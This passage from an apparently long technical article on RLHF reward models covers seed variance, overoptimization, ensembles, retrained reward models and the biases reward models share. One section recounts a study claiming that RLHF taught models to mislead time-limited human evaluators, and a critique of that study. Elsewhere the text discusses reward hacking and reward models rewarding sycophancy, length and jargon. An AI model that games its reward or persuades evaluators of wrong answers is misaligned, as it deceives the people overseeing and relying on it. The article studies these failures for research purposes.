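Razin and colleagues then trained several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families against four public reward models, with three runs per combination. The reward models scored from 65 to 91 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. Which one improved true quality most depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance on every starting policy and produced the largest gain in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for that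 gain to carry over into true quality. Two reward models that work equally well for one starting policy can therefore differ for another.

### How many seeds, how many reward models

Every run also contains noise. In the following invented example, a team trains one starting policy against four reward models, with three policy seeds each, and records the increase in average answer length in tokens.

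| Reward model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| C | 72 | 78 | 66 | 72 |
| D | 30 | 36 | 24 | 30 |

Within each row the runs differ only by chance, with a variance of 36 in every row (a standard deviation of 6 tokens). The four row averages have a mean of 63 and a variance of 636. Seed noise that remains after averaging over three seeds accounts for 36/3 = 12 of that variance, which leaves a between-model variance of 624. The total variance of a single run is therefore 624 + 36 = 660, and about 95% of it comes from the choice of reward model.

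The uncertainty of the overall mean depends on both parts. With J reward models and K seeds each, its variance is

624/J + 36/(J × K)

which for J = 4 and K = 3 comes to 156 + 3 = 159. The standard error is the square root, 12.6 tokens. With so few reward models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 to 103 tokens. The team can say that reward models of this kind lengthen answers, but only roughly by how much.

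Suppose the team had instead used all twelve runs on reward model B. The standard error would have been √(36/12), or 1.7 tokens, and they would have reported a gain of about 90 tokens, give or take 4. That result is accurate for B but badly wrong for RLHF in general, because the interval excludes the average gain of 63 tokens and is far above the 30 that D would have added. More seeds shrink only the second term of the formula. Twelve reward models with one seed each would bring the standard error down to 7.4, but then the team could not tell seed noise from differences between reward models. Six reward models with two seeds each would let them separate the two, with a standard error of 10.3.

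Published measurements of the two parts are rare. The cleanest, from *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses agents in small grid worlds and simulated robots rather than language models. For each of four tasks, the researchers had a language model write five reward functions as code, then trained an agent with PPO on every combination of these functions and five training seeds. In this crossed design, every reward function is run with the same seeds, so the analysis can split the variance into a part due to the reward function, a part due to the seed, and a remainder that includes both their interaction and noise.

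| Task | Reward function | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Find a key, search a corridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Move a robot arm to a target | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Keep a one-legged robot hopping | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The split depended heavily on the task, but the intervals are wide. The reward function's share lies between 66% and 100% for the first task and between 0% and 63% for the hopping robot. The team had first tried a method that needed fewer runs, varying the seed with one fixed reward function and then the reward function with one fixed seed. It gave seeds impossible shares of 276% and 440% on the two robot tasks, so relying on a single anchor run can badly distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues state that their results are not a claim about RLHF, but the design carries over, as does the warning that twenty-five runs still leave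 the shares very uncertain.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent, and measured how much the content of its written reasoning influenced the decision. Three runs with the same reward but different seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A standard test across the evaluation items found each result statistically significant, including the negative one. This test estimates whether the same trained model would behave the same way on more items, not whether another training run would. Mendi and Bent also tested a second reward, designed to make the reasoning matter more, which gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Its average is about 0.06 higher, but that difference is far smaller than the gap between the best and worst runs of the first reward. They conclude that the sample size should be the number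 of training runs, not the number of test items.

How many runs a comparison needs depends on the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with three seeds and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. For a standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, they use the usual approximation for the number of seeds per arm (5% significance level, 90% power):

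n ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. In the invented length example, where σ is 6 tokens, it would take about 8 seeds per reward model to tell apart two whose true gains differ by 10 tokens.

### Reading the results

The table's entries on artifacts apply only if the experimenter has put the scores on one scale, compared the runs at similar KL and repeated each run with several seeds.

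| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as common before RLHF as after, under every reward model | Starting policy | Pretraining and SFT data |
| Increase under one reward model only, absent under several others | Artifact of that reward model, for this starting policy | Another starting policy |
| Increase under A, none under B, no other reward models | A and B differ | A third and fourth reward model |
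| Increase under all reward models from one dataset or base model, absent under others | Bias inherited from that dataset or base model | Scores for matched pairs of answers |
| Similar increase under all reward models, none under random reward | Shared reward bias, or a real advantage of the behaviour | Independent measure of quality |
| Similar increase under all reward models and under random reward | Training procedure | Loss function and normalization |
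| Increase under all reward models, but of very different size | Common cause plus quirks | Variance within and between reward models |
| Increase with some seeds and not others, same reward model | No verdict yet | More seeds |
| No increase under B, and B's policy barely moved | No verdict yet | Scale, variance and β |

### A finding that came from the reward setup

A prominent claim about RLHF shows how the persistence argument can go wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a standard RLHF pipeline makes models better at convincing people without making them more often right. In one task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In another, a coding model wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or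 ten to judge a program. After RLHF they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the setup, while actual correctness hardly changed. They also accepted far more of the wrong outputs. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

Comparing those two reward models amounts to a reward swap, since one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about these stories and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. The effect appeared under both, so RLHF itself seems to be the cause. The programming task used a third kind of reward, a point for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and showed the same pattern.

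Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and found that neither of the two reward models received the story. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could not check whether an answer was correct and could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. The code also cut the policy's copy of each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and GPT-4o judged that about 88% of the shortened stories no longer settled the question. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, the policy had little to learn except persuasion.

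The results also showed signs of the starting policy's influence. After training, the policy chose the same letter, A or B depending on the run, in about 98% of its answers. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward model, in which the score rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which could read longer texts. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

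Because three things changed at once, the team ran one more version with the new model and prompts but the old shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, so the older model or prompts must have contributed to the original decline. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the information missing from the shortened stories, which is more than this comparison supports. They did not test the model and prompts separately because each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days.

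Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were deliberate. They withheld the story from the reward model to study what happens when supervision is weak, since real evaluators with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer. They added that widely used training libraries shorten inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also stressed that they had never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They regard intention as a matter of degree and maintain that the experiment still shows unintended deception.

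The reply argues fairly that weak supervision exists in practice. It gives less support to the original claim about a standard pipeline, because the paper did not mention that the reward models lacked the story. Chandna and colleagues add that the human judges in the earlier work that the design drew on had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. If the story was withheld deliberately, the experiment is still evidence about reward models that cannot check whether an answer is true, and swapping one such model for another could not have revealed the problem. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluations or train on the programming task, where the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. The 14-point rise in approval on that task has therefore not been refuted, and its cause has not been confirmed.

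## Overoptimization and retrained reward models

Detecting overoptimization requires scoring the same answers twice, once with the reward model used to train the policy and once with a judge that had no part in that training. People would be the best judges, but having them rate thousands of answers at every stage of training is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore mostly use a second, held-out reward model as the judge.

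How much a held-out reward model can reveal depends on what it has in common with the driving one. Suppose reward model j gives an answer the score

q + s + e_j

where q is the answer's real quality, s is an error that all the reward models under study make, and e_j is an error of model j alone. Training against j raises the whole sum. A held-out model k gives the same answers q + s + e_k, and because e_k played no part in the training, its average should stay about where it was. The gap that opens between the driving score and the held-out score therefore measures e_j. The shared error s raises both scores equally and shows up only if someone measures q in another way.

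In a hypothetical example, the driving model's score rises by 2 points during training, the held-out model's score by 1.5, and quality as judged by careful human raters by 1. Half a point of the apparent gain comes from errors that only the driving model makes, and another half point from errors that both models make.

### Two halves of one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reports an early test of this kind. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers split the resulting comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies with PPO against one reward model and scored them with the other. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

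The two scores agreed early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used for training gave the higher score. This gap appeared later with larger reward models. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model.

Because the two halves share their labelers and the pretraining behind both models, the gap reveals only errors that come from particular preference pairs. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not conclusive, since both reward models may fail in the same way. They also describe a failure that a second half of the data would probably not expose. For a question about US presidential elections, their reward models strongly favoured a fluent explanation with subtle errors over an honest admission of ignorance. Researchers had written that explanation by hand, so it was unlike the model-written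 answers in the training data. The reward models' most confident mistakes on this test set all followed the same pattern.

The team did collect human judgments for some later runs. Crowdworkers rated the policies higher as training went on, but their ratings did not match what the reward model's scores predicted.

Early in these runs, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a pattern that later work builds on. Bai and colleagues explain that when a policy has changed only slightly, the reward grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

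### A gold reward model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost of human judges by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to define quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

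In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how strongly the improvement wears off. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, it would peak 1.25 standard deviations above its starting level at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples per prompt. Halving b would double both the distance to the peak and its height. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

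Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 and found that it still fitted at N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small d, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

They then varied one component at a time.

- **Reward-model size.** Larger reward models had a smaller b. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, so a small reward model improves the policy as quickly as a large one at first, and its gains run out sooner.
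- **Preference data.** More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did much better.
- **Policy size.** A policy of 6 billion parameters started with better answers and gained less from training than the one of 1.2 billion. Both reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between driving and gold scores.
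- **Optimizer.** PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. When the team compared the two methods at equal driving scores instead, the gold scores were similar, though PPO peaked somewhat higher.
- **KL penalty.** A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though this result may depend on other training settings.

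The policy and the optimizer thus mattered less than the reward model and its data, although two policy sizes are not many.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error. Suppose the driving score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Among answers whose driving score is c points above average, the expected gold score is then above average by

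c · V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V is a variance. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, 75% of any apparent gain is real, however hard the optimization. Noise of this sort wastes effort but never makes answers worse. A falling gold score requires something else, and their explanation is that the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model will go on scoring length highly past the point where it helps.

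They found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. The limit from K follows from the result about the best policy under a KL penalty. For any β, a policy's average reward is at most βK + β log Z. If the starting policy's rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then β log Z equals σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes the bound tightest gives σ√(2K), so a policy 2 nats from its start can gain at most 2σ, and one 8 nats away at most 4σ.

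M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. On average, the best of n normally distributed values is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which caps the gain however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by 41%.

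To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. For each one they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. With the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, while M itself explained 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger reward models. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so whether policies trained by reinforcement learning follow the same law remains open.

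### What a gold model cannot show

Gao and colleagues include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their sample prompts. Out of 10 answers, the one that a reward model with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, and out of 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Driving score | Gold score |
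|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

From the sponge to the tornado, the driving score rises and the gold score falls, which is overoptimization as the experiment defines it. The last row shows a different problem. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so the wrong answer is the best of the three by the experiment's own standard.

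This design counts any error in the gold model as quality. In the notation above, it measures how far the driving model departs from the gold model and sets the shared error s to zero by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since real labelers may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The gold model, the smaller reward models and the policies were all GPT-3 models, so if such models tend to overrate some kind of answer, the experiment would record that answer as an improvement. The gold model is also likely to become less reliable as the policy moves away from ordinary answers, which is where the curves turn down.

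The design still provides good evidence that optimizing against a flawed copy of a known target eventually lowers the score on that target. It can't measure how much quality ordinary RLHF loses, because the target there is uncertain.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured how much reward models trained on human preferences vary with the random seed. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for every combination of size and task.

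The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, continuing a conversation helpfully with the Anthropic data, and summarizing documents without adding anything false. In the third task, the reward came from a model that checks whether one text follows from another.

Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they chose different answers when ranking 16 samples from the policy.

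| Size (TL;DR task) | Accuracy | Same best-of-16 answer, shared pretraining seed | Same best-of-16 answer, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, including on the helpfulness task, although their benchmark scores would make them look interchangeable. By chance, they would pick the same answer about 6% of the time.

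Part of the gain disappears when a different reward model scores the chosen answers. For the largest summarization models, a randomly sampled answer scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 on the reward model that chose it, 2.63 on models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 on models with other pretraining seeds. About 76% of the apparent gain thus remains on models with other pretraining seeds. Another 13% appears only among models with the same pretraining seed, and the last 11% only on the model that chose the answer. Across all sizes and both preference tasks, the share that remains on models with other pretraining seeds at the largest N is between 74% and 81%, and larger reward models do no better than small ones.

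For these summarization models the share is also about 76% at N = 2, so it doesn't fall as selection gets stronger. This matches Gao and colleagues' noise formula, in which a fixed fraction of every gain is spurious. Within this range, part of the optimization goes into exploiting seed-specific errors, but this doesn't lower the held-out score.

Every 2,000 steps of RLHF on the summarization task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most sharply when the KL penalty was weak, and was lowest between reward models with different pretraining seeds. As the policy moved away from familiar answers, it produced ones on which the preference data give little guidance, and the seeds had more effect on how the reward models ranked those answers.

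### Ensembles

If reward models make different errors, combining several models should cancel some of those errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this in language-model RLHF, training the policy on the mean of the scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four of five reward models give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2, the lowest score is −1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.92. The last two rules are more cautious, so one model's low score reduces the answer's combined score much more than it does under the mean.

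Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules, as special cases or approximations, from the general form of their cautious score:

−β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average runs over the reward models' scores r. The expression approaches the mean for very large β and the lowest score for very small β, and for normally distributed scores it gives the variance rule. Taking the lowest score discards the other models' scores, which may explain why it can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. The variance rule also has a practical weakness, since a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

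Coste and colleagues were optimistic about the results. They followed the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main experiments, 44-million-parameter reward models. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

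Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules produced no overoptimization, whereas the mean overoptimized when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong and lost much of its performance as a result.

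Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help, particularly when the members have different pretraining seeds. They measured how often a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. The win rates for 3-billion-parameter reward models with the mean rule were as follows.

| Reward | Summarization, best-of-64 | Helpfulness, best-of-32 |
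|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Because the judge might share errors with the models it judged, they repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Single reward models again did worst. After RLHF, the win rate fell as KL rose in more cases with PaLM 2 as the judge than with T5, so the T5 judge had probably been overestimating quality.

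On the helpfulness task, they found that about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After RLHF, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and the passages they copied from the post became about twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On the factuality task, RLHF with each member of the ensemble made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims have fewer chances to be wrong.

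The ensemble could not prevent these changes because its members mostly agreed on them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that region, where all the members can make the same extrapolation error. The same algorithm lengthened summaries on one task and shortened them on another, so it does not by itself favour longer or shorter summaries.

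The two papers reach different conclusions largely because their reward models were trained on different labels. Flipping a random quarter of the labels favours no particular kind of answer, so the errors are scattered, the ensemble members disagree about them, and a cautious rule can penalize the disagreement. The variance between members started much higher in the experiments with noisy labels. But human preferences may contain consistent leanings that every member learns from the same data.

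Coste and colleagues also judged success by the gold score alone. If their gold model favoured long answers or lists, a policy that produced more of them would have scored better, and the problem could not have been seen in the experiment's results. Differences in optimization may add to the gap. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed KL penalty. They point out that tracking KL and reward during a run, as Coste and colleagues did, can mean measuring a policy before it has fully exploited the reward at that KL distance.

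### Retraining the reward model during RLHF

An ensemble guards against errors without requiring new data. In iterated RLHF, developers instead pause training, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model, and continue.

The reinforcement-learning curve predicts what this should achieve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gain is k times the gain over a distance d/k:

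R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Compared with a single round, k rounds add b · d · log k to the gold score. With b = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds add about 1.4 standard deviations. In deriving the formula, Gao and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. According to the formula, retraining counteracts the decline that begins when the policy leaves the range of the data, but it does not remove the loss that noise causes from the beginning by lowering a.

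Bai and colleagues had already tried the procedure, updating their reward models and policies about once a week. Because the later models also had more data and better settings, the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers and another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among early models, best-of-N selection and policies already trained with RLHF. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. This is nearly a reward swap with human judges, although the training prompts also differed somewhat between the runs. The result shows that part of the shortfall under the original reward model came from a lack of comparisons between good answers.

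New comparisons help only if labelers are asked the right question. For its safety data, the Anthropic team asked crowdworkers to choose the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely how to answer a sensitive request well. Early policies learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Another reward model trained on the same comparisons would probably have rewarded the same reply. The team reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during RLHF and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

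Full retraining is resource-intensive, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a small update at every training step. The reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input along with its text. After each policy update, the reward model's final layers train on a new preference pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2–8.0% over the same algorithm with a fixed reward model, or by 2.9–6.1% after a correction for answer length.

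The method needs no new human labels, but that is also its weakness as a remedy for overoptimization. The reward model ranks the answers in the new pairs itself, so an answer it overrates is labeled as preferred in the next update. The benchmark gains show that the policies improved, but not that the updates corrected any of the reward model's errors.

### Judges that write a verdict

Many newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write down which is better, sometimes after reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared such judges on creative writing, which can't be checked automatically. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes, then used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the judges gave only a verdict, and the other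 half reasoned first. Each judge then supplied preferences to train a policy with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of answers.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained by an untuned reasoning judge was at 542 at the same point. Judges from midway through their own training could also produce better policies than the finished, more accurate judges. Razin and colleagues found the same mismatch between benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training for reward models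 that output a number.

Swapping the judge while keeping the same starting policy removed much of the decline, which suggests an artifact of the reasoning judge. But the gold judge was also a verdict-only model from the Qwen3 family, trained by the same supervised method as the verdict-only judges. If that method produces characteristic errors, the gold judge would overrate policies that exploit them, and the verdict-only judges would look better than they are. Raychev and colleagues' limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive overall. They also caution that their two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason.

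### How much survives a new reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what a single reward model contributes, using their smallest summarization models. They trained policies against either a single reward model or the mean of an ensemble, at five KL penalty strengths, and scored the results with the larger T5 reward model. Lower penalties allow more optimization.

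| KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

All three columns rise and then fall. Between its peak and the weakest penalty, the score drops by about 1.4 points with a single reward model, 0.9 with the ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, and 0.5 with the ensemble of pretraining seeds. Averaging over pretraining seeds removes about two thirds of the decline, and a similar fraction on the helpfulness task. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the summarization score was still rising at the weakest penalty, even for a single model.

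The remaining third is a rough estimate of the errors that the models share. Averaging five models doesn't fully remove each one's own errors, which pushes the estimate up. The larger T5 model learned from the same preferences and can't detect errors it also makes, which pushes the estimate down.

Changing the reward model therefore doesn't eliminate overoptimization itself, because every learned reward model has errors that enough optimization will exploit. Overoptimization doesn't even require a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and related methods also deteriorate at high KL, often before finishing one pass through the preference data.

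Retraining a reward model with a new seed changes which bad answers it overrates. About a quarter of the best-of-N gain disappears on other reward models. That part of the gain, and most of the decline under the small summarization models, are specific to the reward model used for optimization. Ensembles improved results in both cases. More preference data and larger reward models reduce the decline, but the share of the best-of-N gain that disappears stays about the same with larger models.

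The lists, the doubled length and the copying mostly persisted across several reward models with different seeds, and also with the ensemble. Changing seeds can't show where they come from, because all 25 reward models for a task had the same preference labels, architecture and pretraining corpus.

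## Biases that many reward models share

An experimenter can look for a shared bias without training a policy. Each reward model scores pairs of answers that differ in one feature, and the experimenter compares the scores with people's choices on the same pairs. Apart from the human raters' work, this takes a few minutes of computing.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Ordinary preference data can't supply the pairs, because longer answers there often contain more information as well, and a reward model may be right to score them higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore makes its own pairs with GPT-4o, which first rewrites an answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrites the new version to remove the feature. GPT-4o also changes the wording and tone of whatever it rewrites, so the paper compares the two rewrites with each other and not with the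 original answer. Both rewrites contain such changes, so their effects largely cancel out.

One of the paper's example questions is about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short answer lists a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress in 10 words, and the long one covers the same three benefits in 41. Suppose a reward model gives the short answer 1.2 points and the long one 2.0 (the scores are invented). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 0.8-point lead means the model predicts that 69% of people would choose the long answer. If two out of three people then choose the short answer, the pair counts as a disagreement between the reward model and the human majority.

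Testing a hundred such pairs measures how often the reward model picks the long answer, how often people do, and how often the two disagree. The long answers' average lead in reward estimates δ, the length bonus in the log-odds formula.

The shares don't measure how much higher the long answer scores. A reward model that favors the long answer by 0.01 points in 60% of pairs gets the same share as one that favors it by 2 points, but only the second would noticeably lengthen a policy's answers. Rewriting an answer also never changes only its length. In the exercise example, the long answer recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions the hormone cortisol and uses more technical vocabulary, so its higher score could come from the added information or the technical tone as well as from the length.

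### Five features and one dataset

The researchers tested five features on four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, with 100 pairs per feature. The features were length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's framing) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Crowdworkers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

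| Feature | Reward models pick the answer with more of it | People pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models favor length, jargon and vagueness much more than people do. They match people's preference for structure, so a policy that learns from them to write lists is learning something its raters wanted, at least on questions like these.

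Reward models and people can favor a trait at similar rates but choose it in different pairs. On sycophancy, they picked the agreeable answer about equally often but disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs. On jargon, they disagreed on more than half. Picking the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would produce disagreement with people on about 49% of pairs, so these reward models were no better than chance at telling where people welcome technical language.

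Some of the disagreement comes from the human raters. The paper reports how well the three raters agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Length scored 71.9%, so the raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. The human majority on a single length pair is therefore weak evidence, though a gap of 26 points over 100 pairs is too large to be noise.

To find where the biases come from, the researchers counted the features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, on which all four reward models trained. When one answer was a list and the other was not, labelers chose the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, the reward models' choices on the test pairs had an average correlation of +0.36 with the amount of the feature, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. The researchers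 conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in the data.

For jargon, the reward models may instead be reproducing their training labels fairly accurately while the crowdworkers judge differently. The reward models picked jargon in 47.5% of test pairs, close to the labelers' 54.4% and far from the crowdworkers' 20.9%. The crowdworkers differ perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, a feature is easier to notice when nothing else in the pair varies. The data explain the preference for length less well. The labelers' choices in the training sample related to length about as weakly as the crowdworkers' did, yet the reward models favoured it.

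Retraining supports the idea that the training data contribute to these biases. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. With 1,500 such pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together, the jargon rate fell from 47.5% to just over 23% and the length rate from 60.1% to 45.2%, while average accuracy on RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%. The method can also overcorrect. When they applied it to sycophancy alone, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did.

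All four reward models learned from one dataset, so their average can't show whether other data would produce the same biases. The researchers also used three general language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which provide some evidence on this. Like the reward models, these judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, so those two biases aren't limited to Skywork. On sycophancy, the judges behaved quite differently from the reward models, picking the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time.

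### Five stronger reward models

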